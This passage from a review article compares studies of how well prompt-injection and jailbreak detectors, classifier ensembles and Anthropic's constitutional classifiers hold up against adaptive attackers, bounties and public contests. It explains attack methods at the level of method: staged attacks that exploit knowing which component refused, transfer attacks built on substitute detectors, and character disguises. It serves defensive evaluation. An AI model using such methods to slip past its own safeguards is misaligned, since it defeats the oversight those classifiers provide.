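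| None | 35% | 100% | 14 | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 22 | 4% | 95% | 53.5 |
| Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 22 | 6% | 94% | 61 |
| Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 22 | 4% | 82% | 70 |
| PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 0% | 64% | 93 |

With Protect AI's detector in place, adding the extra training as a second layer cut the fixed template's success rate from 31% to 6%. It made no difference against the search, which succeeded 94% of the time with or without it. The other detectors show much the same pattern. The median successful search took two to three times as many queries with the extra training, but almost no additional scenarios became safe within the 800-query budget.

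This supports part of the claim about combined guardrails, because it shows that a second layer can add a lot of protection against known attacks but almost none against an attacker who iterates. It does not show how two good detectors would perform together, which depends on how often they miss the same attacks. McKenzie and colleagues' 71% success rate with a staged attack is more direct evidence about an actual detection ensemble.

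The study also provides little evidence about the misuse classifiers that guard commercial chatbots. All four of its detectors look for prompt injections, and only Model Armor is a commercial product. The jailbreak tests, against RPO and Circuit Breakers, did not involve a separate detector. Anthropic's exchange classifier, one such misuse classifier, is a much larger system than these detectors, has a different purpose, and does not give users a score.

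Nasr and colleagues also excluded one type of defence because their attack would almost always have failed against it. In these systems, the agent settles on a plan before it reads any untrusted material, so planted text cannot add new actions. Such designs suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. Because they were excluded, the results apply only to defences that try to recognise or resist planted text.

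### People against the same defences

The human contest tested the defences without giving the attackers a detector's score. Participants wrote injections for 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, submitted them one at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. Nasr and colleagues did not tell participants that a defence might be present. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

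Both the contest and the automated search have results for 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants as a group succeeded in 100%. The participants did better partly because there were more of them. A scenario counted against the defence if any participant succeeded, and sometimes hundreds of people tried the same one, whereas the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

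The group's result matters to a company with many potential attackers, because one person's discovery is enough to defeat the defence. It is less useful for estimating what one skilled attacker would achieve. Contestants also had a financial reason to persist that many real users lack, although a criminal might have a stronger one.

Measured per submission, however, attacks in two challenges succeeded more often with a detector running. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 9.3% of submissions succeeded in the undefended version of one challenge and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard running. In the other challenge, which used a version of the same model that reasons at length before acting, the rate was 12.8% without Protect AI's detector and 32.5% with it. The contest's scoring probably explains the difference, rather than the detectors weakening the models. The contest rewarded the shortest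 successful injection, so anyone who had found one had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each version that worked raised the success rate per submission.

The opposite problem appears with GPT-5, where 0.0% of submissions in the Protect AI challenge succeeded, with and without the detector. Nasr and colleagues also report that participants beat every challenge, so a few successes were presumably lost in rounding. The success rate per submission can therefore be close to zero for a defence that people eventually defeated.

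### Repeating an attack and revising it

In both the search and the contest, attackers made more attempts and improved their attacks as they went. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body formerly called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, measured the effects of more attempts and better attacks separately in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes its tests on agents that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean a prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task. The paper describes no separate detector, so the results concern the model's own resistance.

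The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks had succeeded against the model 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from UK AISI developed new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and tested them on a separate set, which guards against attacks that work only on the tasks used to create them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments (travel, banking and the messaging service Slack), although the testers had not designed them for those settings.

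CAISI then took five harmful tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The increase was probably limited because some tasks were much harder than others.

One of the five tasks was a long sequence that involved stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. CAISI reports a low success rate for it. Another task, downloading and running a malicious program, often succeeded and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. A developer can learn little about the likely damage from an average over such tasks.

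The two experiments used different sets of tasks, so their increases are not directly comparable. The increase in the first experiment came from better attacks, while the increase in the second came from randomness in the model's behaviour, since the testers retried attacks they already had. Better attacks matter more against a detection ensemble, because resending a blocked prompt unchanged rarely helps.

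### Repeated attempts with safeguards off and on

The figures given earlier for Claude models show that attack success rises with the number of attempts, but they come from more than one benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists the Gray Swan Agent Red Teaming benchmark under tool use, separately from its coding tests. The later figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from what Schneier on Security calls the IPI benchmark. The difference between 33.6% after ten attempts on Opus 4.5 and 2.0% after 15 attempts on Opus 5 is therefore not a clean measure of progress. It is also unclear whether separate detectors were running in either test.

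Comparisons within one benchmark are safer than comparisons across benchmarks. On the IPI benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.9% for its Sonnet 5. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The choice of model can therefore change the success rate eightfold at the same number of attempts.

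The agent's working environment can matter just as much. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, without extra safeguards. The same model was much easier to attack when it operated a graphical interface, as the figures given earlier show. In *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, The Decoder reports that Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and it is again unclear whether separate detectors contributed.

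Few tests compare the same model with its safeguards off and on. Anthropic made this comparison for agents that use a web browser. Its internal attacker was adaptive and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
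| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The earlier safeguards had little effect, while the improved ones cut the success rate to between a fifth and a seventh of the original. The figures measure the safeguards together, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from detectors. The rates are also per attack, and the attacker had 100 tries in each environment. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries could therefore be many times 1.4%, and would be about 76% if the tries were independent.

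Repetition can reduce the apparent benefit of safeguards, as the earlier results for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface show. Safeguards doubled the chance that all 200 attempts would fail, from 21.4% to 42.9%, but the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed at least once. The browser results come from a different model and test, and possibly different safeguards, so the contrast with them is only suggestive.

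### A smaller search against newer models

The largest experiments of this kind on 2026 models concern jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with up to 7,826 harmful requests. The attacker was a language model without safety training, and it saw only the text that the target returned. Franco counted a jailbreak as successful if at least four of five language models from different companies judged the answer harmful.

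| Attack | Effort per request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Six templates, one try each | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording | One try, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated refinement | Up to 12 rounds in eight parallel attempts | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | Three rounds, with weak prompts dropped | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

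The fixed-template rates count every try, while the tree-search rates count each request once. This exaggerates the gap between the two methods, but not by much. The templates produced 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8. Even if each came from a different request, the templates succeeded on at most about 1% of requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. The refinement tests covered only some categories of harm, and their rates are less reliable for comparing models.

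Iteration helped more against Fable 5 than against Fable 5.1. Tree search succeeded 12 times as often as a single persuasive rewording against Fable 5, but only slightly more often against Fable 5.1, because the single rewording already worked on 7.63% of requests. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the comparison between the two Fable models is uncertain. Comparisons between attacks on the same model are less affected.

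It is unclear whether separate detectors were active in Franco's tests. He writes that the tests did not model output filters or monitoring, but he reached the models through a hosted service and does not say whether Anthropic's own classifiers were running there. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 43.9% of the prompts in the two attacks that all three models faced, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. Franco treats an empty reply as the model declining to answer, but a classifier could also have blocked the exchange. When he counted only requests that received an answer, tree search succeeded on 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search therefore came from whatever produced the empty replies.

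The rates also depend on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Across tree search and persuasion together, Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 5.76% under the four-judge rule, 10.39% if one judge was enough, and 1.37% if all five had to agree. The judges saw only answers that an automatic scorer had already flagged, so they could not catch any successes it missed.

These rates of 5% to 9% are far below those Nasr and colleagues measured, although both studies used attacks that responded to the target. The targets and tasks differ, and newer models may be stronger. The budgets also differ. Franco's tree search kept at most four prompts per round and tried three variants of each, which allows about 36 prompts per request over three rounds. Nasr and colleagues criticise tests that run general-purpose attacks, including this type of tree search, on small budgets.

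Franco found that about half of the successful tree searches against the Fable models succeeded in the first round, and he concludes that further iteration gains the attacker little. That conclusion is reliable only for searches of up to three rounds. On undefended GPT-5 Mini, the median successful search by Nasr and colleagues took 58 queries, so the 36-query limit of Franco's tree search would have missed over half of those successes. Franco's results show that a short automated search can still produce harmful answers from these models, but not how much more a longer search would find.

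## Experiments that change what the attacker knows

Besides improving through practice, attackers can start with better information. They may know how a defence works, have a similar detector to practise on, or be able to tell which part of a system blocked them. Few experiments vary this information, and most of those also change something else. The most detailed is STACK, which tests an actual detection ensemble. McKenzie and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI and UK AISI published it in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

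### An open ensemble that stopped ordinary attacks

McKenzie and colleagues built their ensembles from open models. The protected model was Qwen3-14B. In each ensemble, one smaller model, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, classified both the inputs and the outputs. The main test used ClearHarm, a set of questions about weapons, chosen because a real answer could cause severe harm.

The researchers first tried three published attacks that do not adapt to the classifiers. In one, a language model rewords each harmful question persuasively. The researchers made 40 rewordings of each question and counted the question as a success if any of them worked. Another model judged the answers, and an answer counted only if it got full marks for being both specific and convincing.

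Without classifiers, persuasive rewording succeeded on 99% of the questions. Two purpose-built safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma, reduced this to 84% and 13% respectively. The best ensemble, which used a general-purpose model, Gemma 2, given instructions and a few examples, reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 0%.

That 0% applies only to ClearHarm. Persuasive rewording succeeded against the same ensemble on 12% of StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 harmful questions. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that many of these questions also have legitimate uses, so a reworded version can look innocent.

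### An attacker who can see which component refused

The staged attack assumes that the attacker can send requests only to the whole system and sees no scores, but can tell which component stopped each request. The attacker has to get past the input classifier first, because when it blocks a request, the attacker can't see what the later components would have done.

McKenzie and colleagues ran 20 automated searches against the input classifier, each from a different random starting point. They kept three results and ran 20 more searches from each against the output classifier. They then tested four promising combinations on the complete ensemble, again with 40 rewordings per question. The best combination succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm questions.

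The 71% is therefore the best of four results, and a single run would do worse on average. The figure is still relevant to developers because an attacker would also keep the best result. The researchers ran the searches on other sets of harmful questions, so the attack did not depend on practising on ClearHarm.

The searches took 507 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost about $1,000, not counting what the researchers spent on finding good settings. If each round of the search tried all 16 candidates on all 16 sampled questions, one run against the input classifier took about 262,000 queries. The 20 runs together took about 5.2 million, roughly eight times as many as UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues ran the models themselves, so no provider could close their account for sending so many queries.

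The ensemble gave some protection even against this attack. The material that got past the classifiers also distracted the protected model, making its answers less useful. As a result, with the classifiers switched off, the staged attack did worse than plain rewording.

The test's 15% refusal rate on harmless queries favours the defender. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because part of the harmless set came from a collection of innocent questions that models often refuse by mistake. The small classifiers favour the attacker, since a company could afford larger ones and train them for the task. McKenzie and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold for stronger ensembles. When they changed the protected model or used StrongREJECT instead, the attack still succeeded on more than 30% of questions in every case.

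### An attacker who practises on a substitute

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a transfer attack, for an attacker who cannot tell which component refused. They built a substitute ensemble from Qwen3 classifiers with much simpler instructions than the target's. They had the substitute's weights, but the search used only its scores. The finished attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm questions.

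| Attack on the Gemma 2 ensemble | Information used to develop it | Computing for the search | Success on ClearHarm questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording | None about the classifiers | None | 0% |
| Transfer attack | Scores from a substitute ensemble | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 | 33% |
| Staged attack | Which component of the target refused | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 | 71% |

The transfer attack needs far less contact with the target. Once the attacker has finished practising, they send the target only the 40 rewordings of each question, so a company monitoring for suspicious traffic has much less to notice.

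The researchers chose which attacks to use by checking them against the target's individual classifiers, which a real attacker could not do, so the 33% is not a pure transfer result. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a real attacker could test combinations on the whole system instead, but this would take more queries and might miss the best one. They also note that their transfer attack would fail against an output classifier that checks an answer while the model is still generating it, as Anthropic's does.

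### Why the usual scale of access gives the wrong order

Coarse feedback from the real target helped the attacker more than detailed access to a substitute. The transfer attacker had the weights of an entire substitute ensemble and a numerical score for every attempt, which counts as more access on the usual scale from black-box to white-box. The staged attacker saw only the real target's refusals and knew where they came from, yet it succeeded more than twice as often.

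The staged attack used 34 times as much computing, ran more searches and practised on different questions, so some of its 38-point advantage over the transfer attack may come from those differences.

The rise from 0% to 71% also does not measure the value of knowing which component refused. Persuasive rewording did not adapt to the classifiers at all, so the staged attack differed from it in iteration as well as information. The search arithmetic given earlier suggests that this knowledge can save an attacker a great deal of work, but testing that would require running the same search with the source of each refusal hidden, which McKenzie and colleagues did not do.

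### Weaknesses in commercial systems and the advice that followed

The researchers also attacked two commercial models component by component, using different techniques from those in the main experiment. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning switched off, one template produced harmful answers to 79% of 100 questions about biological weapons, and to all 100 when a language model could reword the questions. They also obtained harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, but report no success rate. A slower check on GPT-5 flagged the conversation only after the user had received the full answer.

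In both systems, the researchers could tell which component had blocked a request. Opus 4's responses identified it, while with GPT-5 they could infer it from the system's behavior over several requests. These attacks had no comparison group without that information, so they do not show how much it helped.

The work on Opus 4 does show a limit of feedback that consists only of refusals. The automated search failed on its own because the input classifier blocked every attempt, which left the search nothing to improve on. It became useful only after people had found an approach that sometimes worked. The researchers also had Anthropic's approval, and they write that without it, the number of harmful queries would have led to a ban. Both companies agreed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses.

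McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers make all refusals look alike, for example by having the protected model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request. Attackers can also use response times to infer which component refused, so they suggest running every stage even after an early one has flagged the request. This would use extra computing on requests that will be refused anyway, reducing the computing savings that make a cascade attractive.

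Hiding the source of refusals does nothing against an attacker who develops the attack on a different system. To make such transfer attacks harder, the researchers advise companies to train their classifiers on private data and not to release them or closely related models, including through a public moderation service. They did not measure how much any of these changes would lower the attack success rate.

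### The same search with and without knowledge of the design

A test by Nasr and colleagues better isolates the effect of the attacker's knowledge, although it concerns MELON, a single defence against prompt injection, and not a detection ensemble. MELON runs an AI agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a neutral instruction to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON flags an injection. The defence works best when the attacker does not know about the second run.

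Nasr and colleagues used their automated search against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence, and in 95% when given the MELON paper and code. The informed search quickly found a way to exploit the difference between MELON's two runs, whereas the uninformed search had found injections that avoided detection only by chance.

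The difference is about 15 of the 80 scenarios. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent puts the true gain between about 8 and 30 percentage points. The uncertainty may be larger, because Nasr and colleagues report that repeated runs of their search vary a good deal.

MELON lost most of its protective effect when the attacker knew its design. The search succeeded in every scenario on the undefended model, so MELON stopped 24% of attacks by the uninformed attacker and 5% by the informed one. It did not slow the informed attacker, whose median successful search took 13 queries, compared with 14 without a defence. Nasr and colleagues do not report the median for the uninformed attacker, so it is unclear how much knowing the design reduced the number of queries.

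Their human contest, which kept the defences secret, offers some indirect support. With MELON running, a smaller share of submissions succeeded on five of the six model settings. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard and Protect AI, the share mostly rose. This difference would be expected if MELON depends more on secrecy, but each defence was tested on only one pair of tasks, and no group of participants received details of the design.

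### Help from an open detector against a commercial one

Hackett, Birch and colleagues at the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University tested whether an open detector helps an attacker get past a commercial one in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025). They targeted Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, which returns a decision without a score, using eight automated methods that alter a prompt's wording.

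In one version, the attacker used only Azure's decisions. In the other, the attacker first used scores from Protect AI's open detector to estimate which words mattered most, then sent the altered prompts to Azure. The table shows the average results of the eight methods, along with two reference points. Each percentage is the share of malicious prompts that Azure classified as harmless.

| Prompts sent to Azure Prompt Shield | Prompt injections | Jailbreaks |
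|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 41.1% | 10.3% |
| Reworded using Azure's decisions only | 63.8% | 13.0% |
| Reworded with help from the open detector | 70.0% | 14.6% |
| Disguised with simple character changes | 72.0% | 60.2% |

Using the open detector raised the attack success rate by about six percentage points for prompt injections and less than two for jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues report the changes as relative increases, which makes them look larger. Their biggest gain was 33%, for one method on jailbreaks, where 12 of 78 prompts got through instead of 9. Another method did slightly worse with the open detector.

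The effect on jailbreaks may be small partly because the open detector's developer did not train it to recognise them, so it was a poor substitute for that half of the test. The attack also transferred only a ranking of words, whereas McKenzie and colleagues transferred a finished attack.

The choice of attack mattered much more than the extra information attackers got from having a similar detector. Simple character changes, which require no knowledge of any detector, got 60% of jailbreaks past Azure.

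These figures overstate what an attacker would gain in practice, because they measure only whether a prompt evaded the detector. The researchers checked that altered prompts still worked, but they call for more rigorous measurement. They do not report whether the two versions used the same number of queries. Azure was the only commercial target. Microsoft learned of the techniques before publication, so its current detector may perform differently.

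### Tests with equal budgets

*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of knowledge from that of effort. It compares two ways of choosing an attack, using the same number of trial measurements for each. One picks the attack that looks most dangerous without considering the defence, and the other includes the defence in the calculation. The results are risk scores, not success rates, measured on held-out cases after the defence has acted.

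| Protected model | Trial measurements | Defence ignored | Defence considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 4 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 16 | 0.037 | 0.044 |

On the two Gemma models, choosing the attack with the defence in mind raised the risk score far more than quadrupling the number of measurements did. For Gemma 3, it raised the score by about 0.30, while the extra measurements added at most 0.04. On Qwen 3.8, the risk stayed low whichever way the attack was chosen, and with four measurements, choosing with the defence in mind worked slightly worse.

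The experiment shows that the same kind of knowledge can help an attacker a lot or hardly at all, depending on the protected model. It does not show that knowledge generally helps more than iteration, because the extra measurements were used to select an attack rather than to revise one after each refusal.

The type of knowledge matters too. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail ensemble that Uber uses to check requests to its customer-facing agents and the agents' answers. The paper reports tests against attackers with three levels of knowledge. Knowing exactly which model the guardrail used gave no advantage. Having a word-for-word copy of its list of intents (the kinds of request it is meant to recognise) helped most, but the guardrail still blocked more than 85% of the attacks.

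An agent with a narrow job is easier to protect in this way. A ride-booking assistant can refuse almost everything unrelated to rides, so even an attacker who knows the rules has few kinds of request to exploit. A general chatbot has to answer questions on chemistry and biology, and the line between permitted and forbidden requests is much less clear.

Attackers with a fixed query budget can also benefit from information they gain during an attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that automated attackers limited to 150 queries did better when they could read the target model's reasoning. The tested models had no outside detectors, so the result does not measure how much attackers would gain from seeing how an ensemble reached its decision.

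### How the starting rate limits the effect

The estimates range from almost nothing to about 19 percentage points, excluding the staged attack, where knowledge and effort changed together. Percentage points can understate how useful new information is when an attack already succeeds often, since an attack with a 76% success rate can gain at most 24 points.

Knowledge of MELON's design turned about four-fifths of the attacks' remaining failures into successes. In the Azure test, using the open detector did the same for about 17% of the remaining failures for prompt injections and 2% for jailbreaks. Detailed knowledge of a defence that relies on secrecy therefore helped attackers much more than hints from a loosely similar detector.

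Effects can also be compared using odds, the ratio of successes to failures. Knowledge of MELON raised the odds of a successful attack from about 3:1 to 19:1, a sixfold increase. If the same increase applied elsewhere, a 1% success rate would rise to 5.7%, and a 50% rate would rise to 86%. The gain in percentage points would be largest near the middle of the range.

The results for Qwen 3.8 show that there is no good reason to expect inside knowledge to raise the success rate by the same factor everywhere. A multiplier also can't describe the effect of knowledge when the uninformed attack never works, because six times zero is zero. In that case, knowledge can still help by revealing an approach the attacker would not otherwise have tried. A low success rate for uninformed attackers is therefore weak evidence about how often informed attackers succeed.

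One search against PromptGuard already succeeded in 94% of scenarios, so more information could raise its success rate by at most six percentage points, even if that information cut the number of queries from hundreds to one. Tests with smaller query budgets, or a comparison of the number of queries needed, would show the difference more clearly.

### Why knowledge and iteration are hard to separate

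Researchers who only want to know whether a defence can fail give the attacker both full information and a large budget, because they have no reason to separate the effects of knowledge and iteration. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defences, gives the attacker a small budget and reveals only whether each injection succeeded. A comparison between these two kinds of test would therefore vary both knowledge and budget at once.

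Designers of defences often test only the least informed attacker. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a filter for jailbreaks, distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of the filter, those who know it exists and those who know its exact rule. It tests the filter only against unaware attackers and does not claim that the filter is robust against those who know the rule.

Repeating another team's attack with different information is also difficult. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers do not share the code or models behind their adaptive attacks, because others could misuse them. Even with the code, it may be hard to create an uninformed attacker. A human tester who has read about a defence cannot forget it, and a language model's training data may include the paper describing it.

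An attacker who starts with no information learns something from every response, and may eventually work out what an informed attacker knew from the beginning. Enough queries can make up for missing knowledge, so the measured effect of knowledge depends on when the test stops.

*AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, separates the effect of adapting to feedback from the effect of repeated attempts. The attacker gets three attempts in each of 96 scenarios. In one version it repeats the same injection, and in the other it writes a new one after receiving feedback. The difference in success rate between the versions therefore measures how much adapting helps. That difference shrank to about four percentage points when the scenarios contained an explicit instruction that made even a fixed injection more likely to work.

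The same design could test the effect of knowledge. A tester could describe the ensemble to one attacker but not to another, keep everything else equal, and record success after each attempt. Testing each attacker both with and without information about which component refused would also fill the main gap left by STACK.

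## Bounties and public competitions against deployed classifiers

Software companies have for years paid outsiders bounties to report weaknesses in their systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI now offer such bounties for jailbreaks that get past the classifiers guarding their models. Bounties bring in many more attackers than a research team could employ, and most of them do not have the detector's scores or weights. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, beginning with those for the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025).

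### Anthropic's first bounty

The classifiers take their name from a constitution, a written list of content to allow or block. The list might allow explanations of school chemistry but block advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training uses the list to write thousands of harmless and harmful requests and answers. Anthropic adds translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, then trains an input classifier and an output classifier on all of this text. To cover a new threat, the company can add rules and generate more examples.

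The output classifier runs while the model is still writing, so at each token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful.

Anthropic worked on the bounty with HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, and an estimated 183 of them actively took part. Each tried to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer passed if its rubric score was at least half the average for a model without safeguards. The top reward was $15,000.

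Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to participants, which gave them some inside knowledge. For most of the programme, participants could also resubmit a report once, after learning which of their answers had passed. A real attacker would rarely get this feedback, since checking an answer about weapons takes expertise or a laboratory.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail level, but none answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model. The most successful participant reached that higher standard on six questions by combining several reports. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' own estimates, which may be too high.

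The main weakness of this result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The result shows that a very strict ensemble can withstand thousands of hours of attack, but nobody could sell a chatbot that refused so much.

The scoring also had problems. Many of the best reports relied on very long answers, which gained rubric points through length, or on questions reworded to seem harmless. Sharma and colleagues judge many of these answers much less useful than their scores suggest. Results also depended on the question, with only four reports reaching the half-detail level on the hardest question and more than 30 reaching it on the easiest.

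### What each classifier contributed

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the bounty's prompts against different versions of the system. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the attack success rate per prompt to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that succeeded against the input classifier alone.

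The baseline is only 16% because attackers had to distort their questions to evade the classifiers, and most of the resulting prompts would not have produced a harmful answer even from an unprotected model. The replay also used a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who faced only the input classifier could have focused on evading it, and would probably have succeeded on more than 2% of attempts.

Anthropic then trained classifiers that used less compute and were less strict to detect chemical-weapons content. Anthropic's blog post on the classifiers reports a test on about 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, in which the jailbreak success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Sharma and colleagues had discarded prompts that failed against a model without safety training, so the 86% baseline was much higher than the one in the bounty replay. The system also blocked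 over 95% of 5,681 held-out prompts, which used disguises absent from the classifiers' training data.

The test still favours the defence because nobody revised the prompts after seeing them fail, and the researchers set the classifiers' thresholds partly by how well the classifiers performed on the jailbreak dataset. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

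### The public demonstration

Anthropic next invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used classifiers to detect chemical weapons content. The demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight questions, which participants had to pass in order. An automatic grader told them whether each of the model's answers was detailed enough.

Nobody passed all eight levels of the contest in the first five days. Four participants passed them on the sixth and seventh days, but Anthropic considered only one of their methods a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that works on every question. It judged a second method borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially adapt the method for other questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions but didn't meet the contest's criteria for universality.

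Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same numbers of participants and chats, and both organisations report $55,000 in prize money for four winners. However, the 339 may exclude people who never passed the first question, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing it. If so, four out of 339 overstates the share of all attackers who succeeded.

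The grader made some mistakes, but they probably did not change the main result. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome with a corrected grader. It also regraded the submissions of the two people who passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

The earlier bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in a similar number of hours, but the difference does not mean that the classifiers had become weaker, because the demonstration covered only one type of weapon, had fewer questions and gave instant feedback on every answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

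### Four generations of classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described earlier, reports bounty tests of four successive systems. The first was a newer implementation of the separate input and output classifiers. The second used a single exchange classifier, and the third was a cascade with a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The fourth, the production system, replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

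To train the probe, the researchers had to deal with labels that covered a whole exchange, although the probe gives a score at every token. A harmful answer often begins with harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. They therefore gave the training error at token t the weight

w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe considers harmless get little weight, so a quiet start to a harmful answer costs almost nothing. One confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, because in use it would cut the answer off. On stored attacks, the best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, and removing both the weighting and the averaging gave the worst result of the versions compared.

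The systems differed in cost and strictness as well as design. The table gives computing cost relative to the first system.

| System | Protected model | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
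| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production system costs about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from more efficient software and newer classifier models rather than from the change of design. The production system refused more traffic than either system immediately before it, so some of its resistance to attack may come from being stricter.

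### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions at the half-detail level.

With so few discoveries, chance has a large effect on the rates. The last column below gives exact 95% Poisson intervals, calculated from the published counts on the assumption that discoveries occur independently and at a constant average rate. For a single discovery, the interval for the expected count runs from 0.025 to 5.57, and dividing both limits by the number of queries gives the interval for the rate.

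| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The production system's measured rate is about a quarter of the first system's, but their intervals mostly overlap. This overlap does not prove the rates are equal, so a direct comparison is more informative. If both systems were equally hard to break, the production system would still do at least this well about 15% of the time, given its share of the queries.

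Combining the three later systems gives somewhat stronger evidence that the exchange-based designs improved on the first system. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.008 per thousand. Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 4% of the time. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the Poisson model treats attacks as independent, while one person can report several related ones.

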